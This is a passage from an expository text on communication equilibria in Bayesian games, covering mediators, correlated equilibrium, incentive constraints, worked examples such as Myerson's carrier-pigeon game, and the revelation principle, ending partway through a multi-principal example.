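# Communication equilibria: which payoffs a mediator can achieve in games with private information

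## Private information, correlated signals and the mediator

In a communication equilibrium, each player privately reports what they know to a neutral mediator, who privately recommends an action to each player, and no player can do better by lying or ignoring the advice. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to study how much communication can help people who know different things and whose interests partly conflict. It combines John Harsanyi's earlier model of games with private information and Robert Aumann's earlier discovery that players can gain by acting on correlated random signals.

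### Games with private information

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players*, proposed a way to analyse games whose players are unsure about important facts, such as one another's payoffs. Game theorists now call his model a Bayesian game. It has these parts:

- a finite set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- for each player i, a finite set of types, where a type t_i stands for everything that player i privately knows, and t is the full list of types;
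- a probability distribution p over these lists, the common prior, which all players share before anyone learns a type;
- for each player i, a finite set of actions, with a for the full list of actions chosen;
- for each player i, a payoff u_i(t, a), which may depend on everybody's types and everybody's actions.

The types t are drawn at random according to p. Each player learns only his or her own type, and then all players act at once. Players care about their expected payoffs.

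After learning type t_i, player i believes the others have types t_{-i} with probability p(t_{-i} | t_i) = p(t) / p(t_i), where p is the prior. Two types of the same player can therefore hold different beliefs even though both come from the same prior. *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication* (Gerardi and Myerson, 2005) has an example, used there for another purpose, in which player 1 is of type t1 or v1 and player 2 is of type t2 or v2. The combination (v1, v2) never occurs, and the other three are equally likely. Player 1 of type t1 thinks player 2 is equally likely to be t2 or v2, while player 1 of type v1 is certain that player 2 is t2.

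The model assumes that all beliefs come from one prior, which rules out two people who have seen all the same evidence and still disagree. Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968) calls games with such a prior consistent, distinguishes them from games without one, and shows that the prior in a consistent game is essentially unique. Aumann's *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) interprets the assumption, roughly, to mean that when people's probability estimates differ, the difference should come from their information and experience.

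A strategy in a Bayesian game specifies an action, possibly random, for each of a player's possible types. A Nash equilibrium is a list of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by switching alone. Forges gives a small example in *Correlated Equilibria and Communication in Games*. Player 1 is of type s or type t with probability 1/2 each, player 2 has no private information, and each player chooses a or b. Both players receive the same payoff, shown in the table with player 1's action first.

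| Player 1's type | (a, a) | (a, b) | (b, a) | (b, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

There is a Nash equilibrium in which both players always choose a. Player 1 of type s gets 1 and would get 0 from b, while type t gets 0 and would get −1 from b. Player 2 expects 1/2 from a and would expect −1/2 from b.

How well does player 1 do here? It depends on when one asks. The interim payoff is what a player expects once he knows his own type but not the others', which here is 1 for type s and 0 for type t. The ex ante payoff is what he expects before learning anything, here 1/2. In general, if σ(a | t) is the probability that the players end up choosing a when their types are t, the two are

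U_i(t_i) = Σ_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} | t_i) Σ_a σ(a | t) u_i(t, a)

U_i = Σ_{t_i} p(t_i) U_i(t_i).

A player's ex ante payoff is the average of their interim payoffs, weighted by the probability of each type. If every type has positive probability, a strategy is best ex ante exactly when it is best for each type, so either payoff can be used to test for an equilibrium. Only the interim payoffs show which types gain, since two arrangements can have the same ex ante payoff but give the same type very different interim payoffs. Players usually know their types by the time they can talk to a mediator, so Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, record the result of mediation as a list with one interim payoff for every type of every player.

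### Correlated signals

A mediator can help even when players have no private information. Each player then has only one type, so interim and ex ante payoffs coincide. Myerson's *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* adapts an example of Aumann's in which player 1 chooses x1 or y1 and player 2 chooses x2 or y2. Each cell gives player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | x2 | y2 |
|---|---|---|
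| x1 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| y1 | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: (x1, x2), which player 1 prefers, (y1, y2), which player 2 prefers, and one in which each player chooses by tossing a private fair coin. In the third, all four cells are equally likely, so each player expects (5 + 0 + 4 + 1)/4 = 2.5. The cell (y1, x2) gives each player 4, but it is not an equilibrium, because if player 1 expects x2, he does better by playing x1 and getting 5.

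The players can each expect 3, rather than 2.5, if they watch the same coin toss and play (x1, x2) on heads and (y1, y2) on tails. Nobody has to enforce this. After tails, for example, player 1 expects player 2 to play y2, so y1 gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and x1 gives 0.

A mediator can improve on the coin by telling the players less. The mediator could pick one of the cells (x1, x2), (y1, x2) and (y1, y2) with probability 1/3 each, then tell player 1 only the row and player 2 only the column. If both follow these recommendations, each has an expected payoff of (5 + 4 + 1)/3, or about 3.33.

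If player 1 hears "y1", the cell (x1, x2) is ruled out and the other two are equally likely, so player 2 has heard "x2" or "y2" with probability 1/2 each. Playing y1 then gives player 1 an expected payoff of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and switching to x1 gives (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so player 1 is indifferent and has no incentive to disobey. If player 1 hears "x1", player 2 must have heard "x2", and obeying yields 5 while switching yields 4. By symmetry, player 2 has no incentive to disobey either.

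This is a correlated equilibrium, Aumann's concept, in which players act on private signals that an outside source draws jointly. When the signals are themselves recommendations, a probability distribution μ over action lists is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommended action a_i and every alternative b_i,

Σ_{a_{-i}} μ(a_i, a_{-i}) [u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) − u_i(b_i, a_{-i})] ≥ 0.

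The left side, divided by the probability of hearing a_i, is the average loss from playing b_i when the advice was a_i. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, with independent signals, and so does every public lottery over Nash equilibria.

The inequalities also show why the mediator cannot give both players more than 3.33. Let α, β and γ be the probabilities of (x1, x2), (y1, x2) and (y1, y2). Player 1 obeys "y1" only if 4β + γ ≥ 5β, which means γ ≥ β. Player 2 obeys "x2" only if α + 4β ≥ 5β, which means α ≥ β. So (y1, x2), where each player gets 4, can be no more likely than (x1, x2) or (y1, y2), and β is at most 1/3. The two players' payoffs add up to 6 in (x1, x2) and (y1, y2), 8 in (y1, x2) and 0 in the remaining cell, so their expected total is at most 6 + 2/3, or 3.33 each if split evenly. A lottery over the three Nash equilibria gives a total of at most 6.

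Signals of this sort are limited because whoever draws them knows nothing about the players' types. In Forges's game, player 2 has to choose between a and b without any hint of player 1's type. If player 2 plays a, each player can get at most 1 when the type is s and 0 when it is t. If player 2 plays b, these limits are reversed. The average is therefore at most 1/2, and no outside lottery over such plans can beat the best of them. But if player 1 reports the type to a mediator, who recommends a to both after "s" and b to both after "t", both players get 1 every time. Player 1 has no reason to lie because both players want the same thing, but the problem is harder when their interests differ.

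### What the mediator can and cannot do

In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) describes a trustworthy central mediator with whom each person communicates separately and confidentially. This mediator can receive private reports, randomise, send private recommendations, and commit in advance to a rule that sets the probabilities of recommendations given the reports. The next section defines this rule formally.

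The two-by-two game shows why privacy and commitment matter. If player 1, advised to play y1, learned that player 2 had been advised to play x2, player 1 would switch to x1 and get 5 instead of 4. The mediator can therefore use the cell (y1, x2) only if the advice is private. The mediator must also commit to the lottery. If it instead always recommended (y1, x2), the cell with the largest total payoff, player 1 would know player 2's advice and disobey. The players follow the advice only because the mediator will sometimes send them to a cell that one of them likes much less.

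The mediator cannot check whether a report is true, pay anyone for honesty or good behaviour, or force anyone to follow advice. The payoffs remain those of the original game. In the two-by-two game, a bonus of 1 to each player for obeying would be enough to keep them at (y1, x2), but this mediator cannot offer one. Other mediators in the literature have wider powers, such as knowing the players' types without asking or enforcing agreements.

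A mediator's inability to check reports can make a plan fail even when the traders are willing to follow its recommendations, as an example in Myerson's lecture shows. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, a buyer values it at $100 or $20, and all four combinations are equally likely. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, recommends a sale at the price halfway between. Myerson assumes that the traders accept the recommended terms as long as neither loses by them, so lying is the only problem. Suppose the buyer is honest and the seller's true value is $0. If the seller reports $0, he sells at $10 or $50 with equal chances and expects a profit of $30. If he claims $80, he sells at $90 to the $100 buyer and not at all to the $20 buyer. He then expects $45, so he lies and the plan fails.

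Myerson fixes this by making a claim of $80 less rewarding for the seller. If the seller reports $80 and the buyer $100, the sale now happens with probability 5/6, at $80. If they report $0 and $20, it also happens with probability 5/6, at $20. If they report $0 and $100, it always happens, at $50. The $0 seller now expects ½ · 5/6 · 20 + ½ · 50, or $33.33, from telling the truth, and the same amount, ½ · 5/6 · 80, from lying. As a result, one time in twelve, a sale that would have benefited both traders does not take place. The fix also depends on keeping the reports confidential. If the $0 seller learned that the buyer had reported $100, claiming $80 would bring an expected 5/6 · 80, about $67, compared with $50 for telling the truth.

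A mediator in a Bayesian game faces both adverse selection, because players have private information, and moral hazard, because nobody can monitor their actions. A player may lie about their type and then disobey the mediator's advice, knowing it was based on the lie.

### Where the idea came from

Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, began this line of work by letting players base their actions on events outside the game. Forges and Ray (2024), in a retrospective with the same title, report that he was mainly interested in random devices whose odds people may disagree about, such as horse races, and that the name "correlated equilibrium" first appeared in a 1974 paper by Rosenthal. A 1982 paper by Myerson introduced private reports. In it, a principal, such as the owner of a corporation, coordinates agents who have private information and take unobservable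 actions. The principal has his own aims, so he is not a neutral mediator, but Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024), in *Interacting mechanisms*, find the communication equilibrium already implicit in the framework. The concept became a subject in its own right in 1986, when *Econometrica* published *An Approach to Communication Equilibrium* (Forges, 1986), which had circulated as a discussion paper since 1984, and *Multistage Games with Communication* (Myerson, 1986). When no player has private information, communication equilibrium reduces to Aumann's concept, because a player with a single type has nothing to report.

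In the two small games above, the best a mediator can achieve is a payoff of 1 for each player in Forges's game and, if the players are to receive equal payoffs, 3.33 each in Aumann's. The general problem is to find all the payoffs a mediator can achieve in any Bayesian game, not only the highest. A list of interim payoffs, one for each type of each player, is achievable if a mediator can commit to a rule that produces it and under which the players would choose to be honest and obedient.

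## The definition of a communication equilibrium

Game theorists call the mediator's rule a communication device and write it as a function q. If the players report the list of types t, the mediator recommends the list of actions a with probability q(a | t). For each t, these probabilities sum to 1 over all a. The mediator announces q before the players report their types, and then follows it.

Both small games above had devices of this kind. In Forges's game, q puts probability 1 on (a, a) after the report s and on (b, b) after the report t. In Aumann's game nobody has anything to report, so q is a single lottery that puts probability 1/3 on each of three cells.

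### The game with a mediator

Adding a device to a Bayesian game creates a longer game, which Vida and Forges set out in five steps:

1. Each player i learns his or her type t_i, as in the original game.
2. Each player privately reports a type to the mediator. The report can be any of that player's possible types, true or false.
3. The mediator draws a list of actions a, using the probabilities q(a | t) for the list t of reported types.
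4. The mediator privately tells each player i the action a_i, and nothing else.
5. All players choose actions at once and receive the payoffs of the original game.

The payoffs in step 5 depend on the players' true types and the actions they actually take. Reports and recommendations affect these payoffs only by influencing those actions.

Player i chooses a report at step 2 and an action at step 5. A complete plan therefore specifies a report for each true type and an action for each combination of true type, report and recommendation. An honest player always reports the true type, and an obedient player always plays the recommended action. If all players are honest and obedient, they play a with probability q(a | t) when their true types are t, so the earlier formula for the interim payoff U_i(t_i) applies with q in place of σ.

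The device is a communication equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the five-step game for every player to be honest and obedient. This means that no player can raise their own expected payoff by changing plans while the others remain honest and obedient.

### One inequality for lying and disobeying

A player of type t_i who wants to deviate has two things to decide. One is which type t_i′ to report. The other is a rule δ_i for replacing recommendations, so that the player takes the action δ_i(a_i) when the mediator recommends a_i. The device q is a communication equilibrium exactly when

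U_i(t_i) ≥ Σ_{t_{-i}} p(t_{-i} | t_i) Σ_a q(a | t_i′, t_{-i}) u_i(t, (δ_i(a_i), a_{-i}))

for every player i, every true type t_i, every report t_i′ and every replacement rule δ_i.

The right side is the payoff from deviating, and its parts are as follows:

- p(t_{-i} | t_i) is player i's belief about the others' types. It still depends on the true type, because lying to the mediator does not change what player i knows.
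- q(a | t_i′, t_{-i}) is the probability that the mediator recommends a after hearing player i's report t_i′ and the others' true types. The others' reports are true because a Nash equilibrium tests one player's deviation while everyone else keeps to the plan.
- u_i(t, …) is player i's payoff at the true types t, including the true t_i.
- (δ_i(a_i), a_{-i}) is the list of actions in which player i plays the replacement and the others do as the mediator told them.

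Random deviations need no separate check. A player who randomises among several plans gets an average of those plans' payoffs, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

Definitions in the literature differ slightly in form. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) describes a deviation by two functions, one from types to types for the lie and one from actions to actions for the disobedience. It also weights each term by the joint probability p(t) instead of p(t_{-i} | t_i), which only multiplies both sides by p(t_i). Myerson (1986) stated the condition ex ante, requiring that no player expect to gain by manipulating reports or actions. This agrees with the interim version as long as every type has positive probability. Koessler and Skreta (2026) still use the same inequality in *Informed communication equilibrium*.

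Some familiar conditions are special cases. If δ_i leaves every recommendation as it is, the inequality concerns honesty alone. If the report is true, it concerns obedience alone, and it can then be split up by recommendation. For every a_i that the mediator might recommend and every alternative b_i,

Σ_{t_{-i}} Σ_{a_{-i}} p(t_{-i} | t_i) q(a | t) [u_i(t, a) − u_i(t, (b_i, a_{-i}))] ≥ 0.

When each player has only one type, this is Aumann's condition for a correlated equilibrium. The inequality also covers a player who ignores the mediator's recommendations, since δ_i can pick the same action after every recommendation. The other players still follow advice that the mediator based partly on that player's report.

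The inequality rules out gains from deviations by a single player, but not by a group. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* gives an example in which each of n players chooses 0 or 1. If at most one player chooses 1, everyone gets 0. If two or more choose 1, they get 1 and the others get −1. A mediator who recommends 0 to everybody satisfies the inequality, since a single player who switches to 1 still gets 0, but any two players could gain by switching together. The paper therefore also defines a stronger version, in which no coalition of up to k players can make all its members better off by coordinating their lies and disobedience.

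### Why the two must be ruled out together

A device may not be a communication equilibrium even if it passes two simpler checks, one of honesty assuming that players obey and one of obedience assuming that they are honest.

Suppose player 2 knows the result w of a fair coin toss, takes no action and always receives the same payoff. Player 2 then has no reason to lie about the coin. Player 1 does not know w and chooses "heads", "tails" or a safe action. Player 1 is one of two types:

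- Type s earns 1 for choosing the opposite of w, 0 for matching it and 0.6 for the safe action.
- Type s′ earns 1 for matching w and 0 for anything else.

The mediator uses the following device. If player 1 reports s′, the mediator recommends the side of the coin that player 2 reported. If player 1 reports s, the mediator recommends the safe action. Type s′ is content, since honesty and obedience bring the highest possible payoff of 1. Type s has these options:

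| Type s reports | and then | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| s | plays safe, as recommended | 0.6 |
| s′ | follows the recommendation | 0 |
| s | ignores the recommendation and guesses the coin | 0.5 |
| s′ | plays the opposite of the recommendation | 1 |

Type s loses by lying and then obeying, because the advice is meant for a player with the opposite tastes. Type s also loses by reporting honestly and then disobeying, because an honest type s never learns the result of the coin toss. But if type s lies, the recommendation reveals the result, and doing the opposite of what is recommended gives a payoff of 1. Honesty and obedience give only 0.6, so this device is not a communication equilibrium.

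How much can the mediator tell type s′ if type s is to go on playing safe? Suppose that, after a report of s′, the mediator recommends the right side of the coin with probability r and the wrong side otherwise. A type s who lies and reverses the advice now gets r, so r can be at most 0.6. At r = 0.6 all the constraints hold. Type s gets 0.6 from honesty and obedience, 0.6 from lying and reversing, and no more than that from anything else. Type s′ gets 0.6 from following the advice, 0.4 from reversing it, and 0.5 from reporting s and guessing. Someone who checked honesty and obedience separately would have concluded that r = 1 was possible, and so would have overstated the payoff of type s′ by 0.4. (A mediator who has no need for type s to play safe can do better by recommending the opposite of the coin to s and the coin itself to s′, which gives both types 1.)

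The joint condition can be checked without testing every replacement rule. With three actions there are 27 such rules for each pair of a true type and a report. For a given pair, one can find the best reply to each recommendation separately and add up the resulting payoffs, weighted by the probability of each recommendation. The total is the highest expected payoff that this type can get from this report under any of the 27 rules.

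Gerardi and Myerson point out that a player who has lied may well prefer to disobey afterwards, even under a device that meets the condition. The equilibrium still holds because the inequality already includes what a liar gains by disobeying, and an honest player assigns zero probability to the others having lied.

### The carrier-pigeon game

In a sender-receiver game, one player has all the information and another takes all the actions. These games are easier to work through by hand because they have no joint deviations. The sender, who receives no recommendation, can only lie, and the receiver, who makes no report, can only disobey.

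One such game comes from Myerson, and *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) gives its payoffs. The state is A or B with equal probability, and only the sender knows which. The receiver chooses X, Y or Z. Each cell shows the sender's payoff, then the receiver's.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

The receiver prefers X in state A and Z in state B, while Y gives the receiver a payoff of 2 in either state. If the receiver thinks that A has probability π, the expected payoffs are 3π from X, 2 from Y and 3(1 − π) from Z. So X is best when π is at least 2/3, Z is best when π is at most 1/3, and Y is best in between. The sender likes X most in state A and Y most in state B, and dislikes Z in both.

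Without communication, π is 1/2 and the receiver chooses Y. The sender gets 0 in state A and 2 in state B, so the ex ante payoffs are 1 for the sender and 2 for the receiver.

Suppose the mediator passes on everything, recommending X after report A and Z after report B. The receiver would obey if the reports were honest. The sender is honest in state A, where the truth yields 2 and a lie yields −1. In state B, the truth leads to Z and a payoff of 0, while reporting A leads to X and a payoff of 1. The sender therefore lies in state B, so the recommendation X carries no information and the receiver goes back to Y.

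The mediator could remove the sender's reason to lie by recommending Y instead of Z after the report B. The sender would then be honest, since honesty gives a payoff of 2 in each state, the highest available in either. But the receiver would disobey, because a recommendation of Y reveals that the state is B, where playing Z gives the receiver a payoff of 3 instead of 2.

Myerson's solution is to use an unreliable messenger. The sender has a carrier pigeon that gets lost with probability 1/2 if released. The sender releases it in state A and keeps it at home in state B. The receiver plays X if the pigeon arrives and Y if it doesn't.

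A mediator can do the same thing without a bird. After report A, the mediator recommends X or Y with probability 1/2 each, and after report B, the mediator always recommends Y. In symbols, q(X | A) = q(Y | A) = 1/2 and q(Y | B) = 1. The two states and the two recommendations give four cases to check.

| Case | Payoff from honesty or obedience | Payoff from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| Sender in state A | ½ · 2 + ½ · 0 = 1 | 0 from reporting B |
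| Sender in state B | 2 | ½ · 1 + ½ · 2 = 1.5 from reporting A |
| Receiver hears "X" | 3 | 2 from Y, 0 from Z |
| Receiver hears "Y" | 2 | 1 from X, 2 from Z |

In the last row, the receiver hears "Y" whenever the state is B, which has probability 1/2, and half of the time when the state is A, which adds 1/4. After "Y", the state is A with probability (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3 and B with probability 2/3. The expected payoff is 3 · 1/3 = 1 from X and 3 · 2/3 = 2 from Z. The receiver is indifferent between Y and Z, so obeying is a best reply.

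All the constraints hold, and both players gain. The sender gets 1 in state A and 2 in state B, for an average of 1.5, up from 1. The receiver gets 3 or 2 with equal probability in state A and 2 in state B, for an average of 2.25, up from 2. The sender's gain comes entirely from state A, where the interim payoff rises from 0 to 1.

*An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* notes that this is not the only equilibrium. In another, the sender reports A in every state and the receiver plays Y after every recommendation. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, and both get the same payoffs as without communication. The definition requires only that honesty and obedience be one equilibrium of the five-step game.

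### Why noise helps

A worse messenger can leave both people better off because of what the receiver concludes when no pigeon comes.

If the sender released a pigeon only in state A and every pigeon arrived, the receiver would know that the state was B when none came. The receiver would then play Z, the sender's worst outcome, so the sender would want to release a pigeon in state B as well. If pigeons often get lost, the receiver cannot tell a lost pigeon from one that was never released. When none arrives, the receiver still thinks that B is more likely, but is unsure enough to play Y, which is what the sender wants in state B. The sender therefore has no reason to release a pigeon in state B, and a pigeon that arrives is reliable evidence of A.

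Because of this cover, the receiver sometimes plays Y in state A, when X would suit both players better. A good device makes this happen as rarely as possible. Let r be the probability that a released pigeon arrives. When none arrives, the probability of A is (1 − r)/(2 − r), and the receiver is willing to play Y only if this is at least 1/3, which means that r is at most 1/2. Within that limit, the sender's expected payoff is 1 + r and the receiver's is 2 + r/2, so both prefer a more reliable pigeon. If r is above 1/2, the receiver plays Z when no pigeon comes, so the sender in state B starts releasing pigeons and the plan is no longer an equilibrium. This is why the pigeon in the example arrives exactly half of the time.

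The sender cannot supply the noise by randomising. Suppose that every pigeon arrives and that the sender promises to release one only half of the time in state A. If the receiver believed this, they would choose X when a pigeon arrived and Y when none did. But in state A the sender gets 2 from X and 0 from Y, so the sender would always release a pigeon. The receiver can foresee this and would not believe the promise. The mediator, or the weather, can randomise because it has no stake in the outcome.

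The pigeon helps because its message sometimes fails to arrive, but a channel that sometimes delivers the wrong message can also help. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024) gives an example with two equally likely states and five actions. The sender's payoff is again listed first.

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | a4 | a5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State s1 | 0, 10 | 1, 0 | 5, 9 | 3, 4 | 2, 7 |
| State s2 | 1, 0 | 0, 10 | 3, 4 | 5, 9 | 2, 7 |

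Without communication, the receiver plays a5, and the payoffs are 2 and 7. If the receiver learned the state, he would play a1 in s1 and a2 in s2. That would give the sender 0, and she could get 1 by lying in either state. Suppose a mediator passes on her report with probability 1/3 and otherwise sends the receiver one of the two messages at random. The message is then correct with probability 1/3 + 2/3 · 1/2 = 2/3.

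A receiver who hears "s1" expects 7.33 from a3, 7 from a5, 6.67 from a1 and less from the other actions, so he plays a3. By symmetry, he plays a4 after "s2". The sender gets 2/3 · 5 + 1/3 · 3 = 4.33 if she is honest and 3.67 if she lies. The sender therefore strictly prefers honesty, the receiver strictly prefers obedience, and the payoffs rise from (2, 7) to (4.33, 7.33).

An accuracy of two-thirds is convenient here but not optimal. If the message is correct with probability r, the receiver is willing to play a3 after "s1" as long as r is between 0.6 and 0.8. Below 0.6 he plays a5, and above 0.8 he plays a1. At r = 0.8 the sender gets 4.6 and the receiver gets 8, so both would prefer this more accurate mediator. As with the pigeon, more accuracy helps both players until the receiver becomes confident enough to play a1, which hurts the sender.

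Noise does not resolve every conflict of interest. If the sender in the pigeon game preferred X to Y in state B, she would release the pigeon in both states however unreliable it was, because each arrival would raise her payoff. Noise helps in the actual game only because Y is her favourite in state B.

An older use of noise in surveys runs into this difficulty. In 1965 Warner proposed that people answering a sensitive question first roll a die in private. If it shows 1 to 4, they answer whether they have the embarrassing trait, and otherwise whether they have the ordinary one. Suppose one person in ten has the embarrassing trait and everyone answers truthfully. The probability that someone has it is about 18% after a "yes" and 5% after a "no". A "yes" carries much less stigma than under direct questioning, where it would be conclusive, but a "no" still looks better. As Blume, Lai and Lim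 recount, Ljungqvist's 1993 model of the method assumes that people also get some satisfaction from telling the truth. Noise can then reduce the stigma enough for that satisfaction to outweigh it, whereas the sender in the pigeon game needs no taste for honesty.

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that the pigeon's advantage extends beyond the example with two states and three actions. In its model, which is a standard one, the sender knows a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action that matches the number, while the sender wants a somewhat higher action. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and the one they want. With some probability, the receiver sees a randomly drawn message instead of the one the sender sent, and cannot tell the difference. For almost every degree of sender bias, a small enough amount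 of this noise raises welfare. The right amount achieves the best payoff that any communication device could deliver in that model, although devices in general can do far more than garble a message.

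## Why direct reports and recommendations are enough

Players can communicate in many ways that are very different from the five-step game. They can talk face to face or send letters through a lawyer. A mediator can ask about things other than types and reply with hints instead of recommended actions. There are infinitely many such arrangements, so nobody could study them all one by one.

The revelation principle implies that direct reports and recommendations are enough. Take any Bayesian game, add any system of communication before the players act, and pick any Nash equilibrium of the resulting longer game. Some communication equilibrium of the original game has the same outcome, meaning that for every list of types t, the players choose each list of actions a with the same probability. Their interim payoffs are therefore the same too. Vida and Forges note that the result covers conversations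 that may go on forever and systems with a mediator at every stage. Conversely, every communication equilibrium outcome can be achieved by adding a system of communication, because a communication device is itself such a system.

Several economists, including Myerson, had proved narrower versions of this result by 1979. Myerson's 1982 paper on principals and agents gave a general version. Forges and colleagues point out that the paper states only a consequence, that the principal's best direct arrangement is also the best of all arrangements. Its proof, however, establishes that direct arrangements achieve the same set of outcomes as all arrangements.

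### The proof

In a system with one round of communication, each player i privately sends a report r_i from a fixed set, which need not be related to types. The system then sends each player i a private message m_i, choosing the list of messages m with probability g(m | r) after the list of reports r. In equilibrium, type t_i of player i sends r_i with probability ρ_i(r_i | t_i). After sending r_i and receiving m_i, this type takes action a_i with probability τ_i(a_i | t_i, r_i, m_i).

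A mediator can replace the system by playing everyone's part in it. The players report their types, and the mediator then does four things:

1. For each player i, the mediator draws a report r_i, using the probabilities that the reported type uses in equilibrium.
2. The mediator draws a list of messages m, using the probabilities g(m | r).
3. For each player i, the mediator draws an action a_i, using the probabilities that the reported type uses after r_i and m_i.
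4. The mediator privately recommends a_i to player i.

This procedure defines a communication device:

q(a | t) = Σ_r Σ_m [Π_i ρ_i(r_i | t_i)] g(m | r) [Π_i τ_i(a_i | t_i, r_i, m_i)].

If everyone is honest and obedient, the outcome is the same as in the original equilibrium. We still need to show that nobody gains by lying or disobeying.

Suppose that player i has type t_i, reports t_i′ and replaces each recommendation a_i with δ_i(a_i). In the original system, player i could have sent a report as type t_i′ would, waited for the message, worked out which action a_i type t_i′ would then take, and played δ_i(a_i) instead. Both deviations give player i the same payoff because the other players' actions have the same probabilities in both cases. This payoff is the right side of the inequality that defines a communication equilibrium. It cannot exceed U_i(t_i), the payoff from keeping to the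 original strategies, because those strategies formed a Nash equilibrium. The argument works for every player, type, report and replacement rule, so q is a communication equilibrium.

The same reasoning covers longer conversations, including those in which players talk directly to each other. The mediator simulates the whole conversation, and the deviating player copies everything type t_i′ would have said and changes only the final action.

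In effect, the mediator acts as each player's representative and uses the strategy that the player would have chosen anyway. Lying to the mediator only makes it use a strategy meant for a player with different private information. Obedience is no harder, because an honest player learns no more than in the original system. There, the player saw the message m_i and found a_i to be a best action after every message that led to it. Now the player learns only that one of those messages came up, and an action that is best after each of them is also best on average.

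### Simulating the pigeon

In the carrier-pigeon game, the system has two possible reports, releasing the pigeon and keeping it at home, and two possible messages, a pigeon and no pigeon. If the sender reports state A, the mediator simulates a release, tosses a coin to decide whether the pigeon arrives, and recommends X if it does and Y if it does not. If the sender reports state B, the mediator simulates keeping the pigeon at home and recommends Y. This is the device from the last section.

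Reporting A in state B gives the same payoffs as releasing the pigeon in state B, and playing Z after hearing "Y" gives the same payoffs as playing Z when no pigeon comes. Neither deviation is profitable with the real pigeon, so neither is profitable here.

The proof must match each deviation available with the mediator to one in the original system, but not the reverse. A slightly richer system shows why. Suppose the sender has a white pigeon and a grey one, each of which gets lost half the time, and can release at most one. In one equilibrium, she releases a pigeon of random colour in state A and neither in state B, while the receiver plays X if a pigeon arrives and Y otherwise. The simulation produces the same device as before, because the colour never affects the recommendation. The receiver originally had three possible observations and so 27 plans for responding to them. With the mediator,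 the receiver hears only "X" or "Y" and has nine plans, each of which copies one of the 27. The other 18 respond differently to white and grey, so they have no counterpart with the mediator, and the proof doesn't need one.

The principle also reduces the search for good arrangements to a search for a good direct device. *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems* (Myerson, 1987) applies it to a sender-receiver game due to Farrell in which substantive communication is impossible without some noise. The principle implies that no kind of noise in such a game can do better than the best direct device.

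### What the proof relies on

The simulation works only if the mediator keeps to the rule after hearing the reports. Suppose the mediator in the pigeon game wants the players to do well and can change the plan at any time. Both players prefer X to Y in state A, so the mediator would always recommend X after a report of A. This mediator would work like a pigeon that always arrives, and the plan would fail for the same reason. With a real pigeon, the players can achieve an outcome that they can't achieve with this mediator, because nobody can make a lost pigeon arrive.

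Partial versions of the revelation principle can hold when commitment is weaker. *Mechanism Design with Private Communication* (2006) considers a principal who hears from each agent privately and could manipulate the reports. It proves a revelation principle for this case by adding constraints that ensure the principal can't gain from manipulation.

Recommendations must also be private. In Aumann's two-by-two game, the players' total payoff can reach 6.67 with private recommendations but only 6 with public ones. The players can overcome this limit if they can send the mediator more than their types. Suppose each player privately sends a random 0 or 1. The mediator picks a cell as before and announces both actions publicly, but swaps the names of a player's two actions if that player sent a 1. Each player can decode only their own action, so the total can again reach 6.67.

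Lehrer and Sorin (1997) proved in *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* that a mediator who receives private messages and makes one public announcement can produce any correlated distribution with rational probabilities. They also apply the method to communication equilibria. Gerardi (2002) notes in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information* that the mediator does not need to randomise. When announcements are public, richer reports can therefore achieve more than reports of types alone.

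The proof also assumes that every type can send any report. A player who claims to be type t_i′ must have been able to do whatever type t_i′ did in the original system. This fails if, for example, only type t_i′ holds a certain document.

The proof uses Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no player gain by departing from the plan. Gerardi shows that when some combinations of types are impossible, the principle can fail under sequential equilibrium, a stricter concept that also requires sensible behaviour after events that should never happen. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, find a related failure in games with several stages.

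### Several mediators at once

The simulating mediator hears from every player and replaces the entire system. The principle also holds when several principals each run their own arrangement, provided each agent deals with only one of them. Forges and colleagues consider two corporations, each with a principal and agents, whose payoffs may depend on what happens in the other corporation. If one corporation's arrangement is fixed, direct reports and recommendations are enough in the other.

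The case for direct reports and recommendations is harder to make when agents deal with several principals, because what agents learn from one can affect what they tell another. In *Keeping the Agents in the Dark*, Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) study principals who each commit to a rule for making a decision, while agents have private information but take no actions that affect payoffs. A standard mechanism in this setting turns the agents' messages into a decision. A single principal would gain nothing by also sending the agents private messages, but Attar and colleagues show that such messages can matter when there are several principals.

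In one example, principal 2 chooses left or right, and principal 1 has four options. The state is L with probability 1/4 and H with probability 3/4, and only one of two agents knows which. Both principals get 10 if principal 1 picks the option that fits both the state and principal 2's decision, and both take a loss otherwise. The principals cannot talk to each other.

Suppose principal 1 learns principal 2's decision and picks the option that fits both that decision and the state the informed agent reports. The informed agent's payoffs are then as follows.

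| True state and report | Principal 2 chooses left | Principal 2 chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| State L, reports L | 3 | 7.5 |
| State L, reports H | 5 | 3.5 |
| State H, reports H | 9 | 5 |
| State H, reports L | 7 | 9 |

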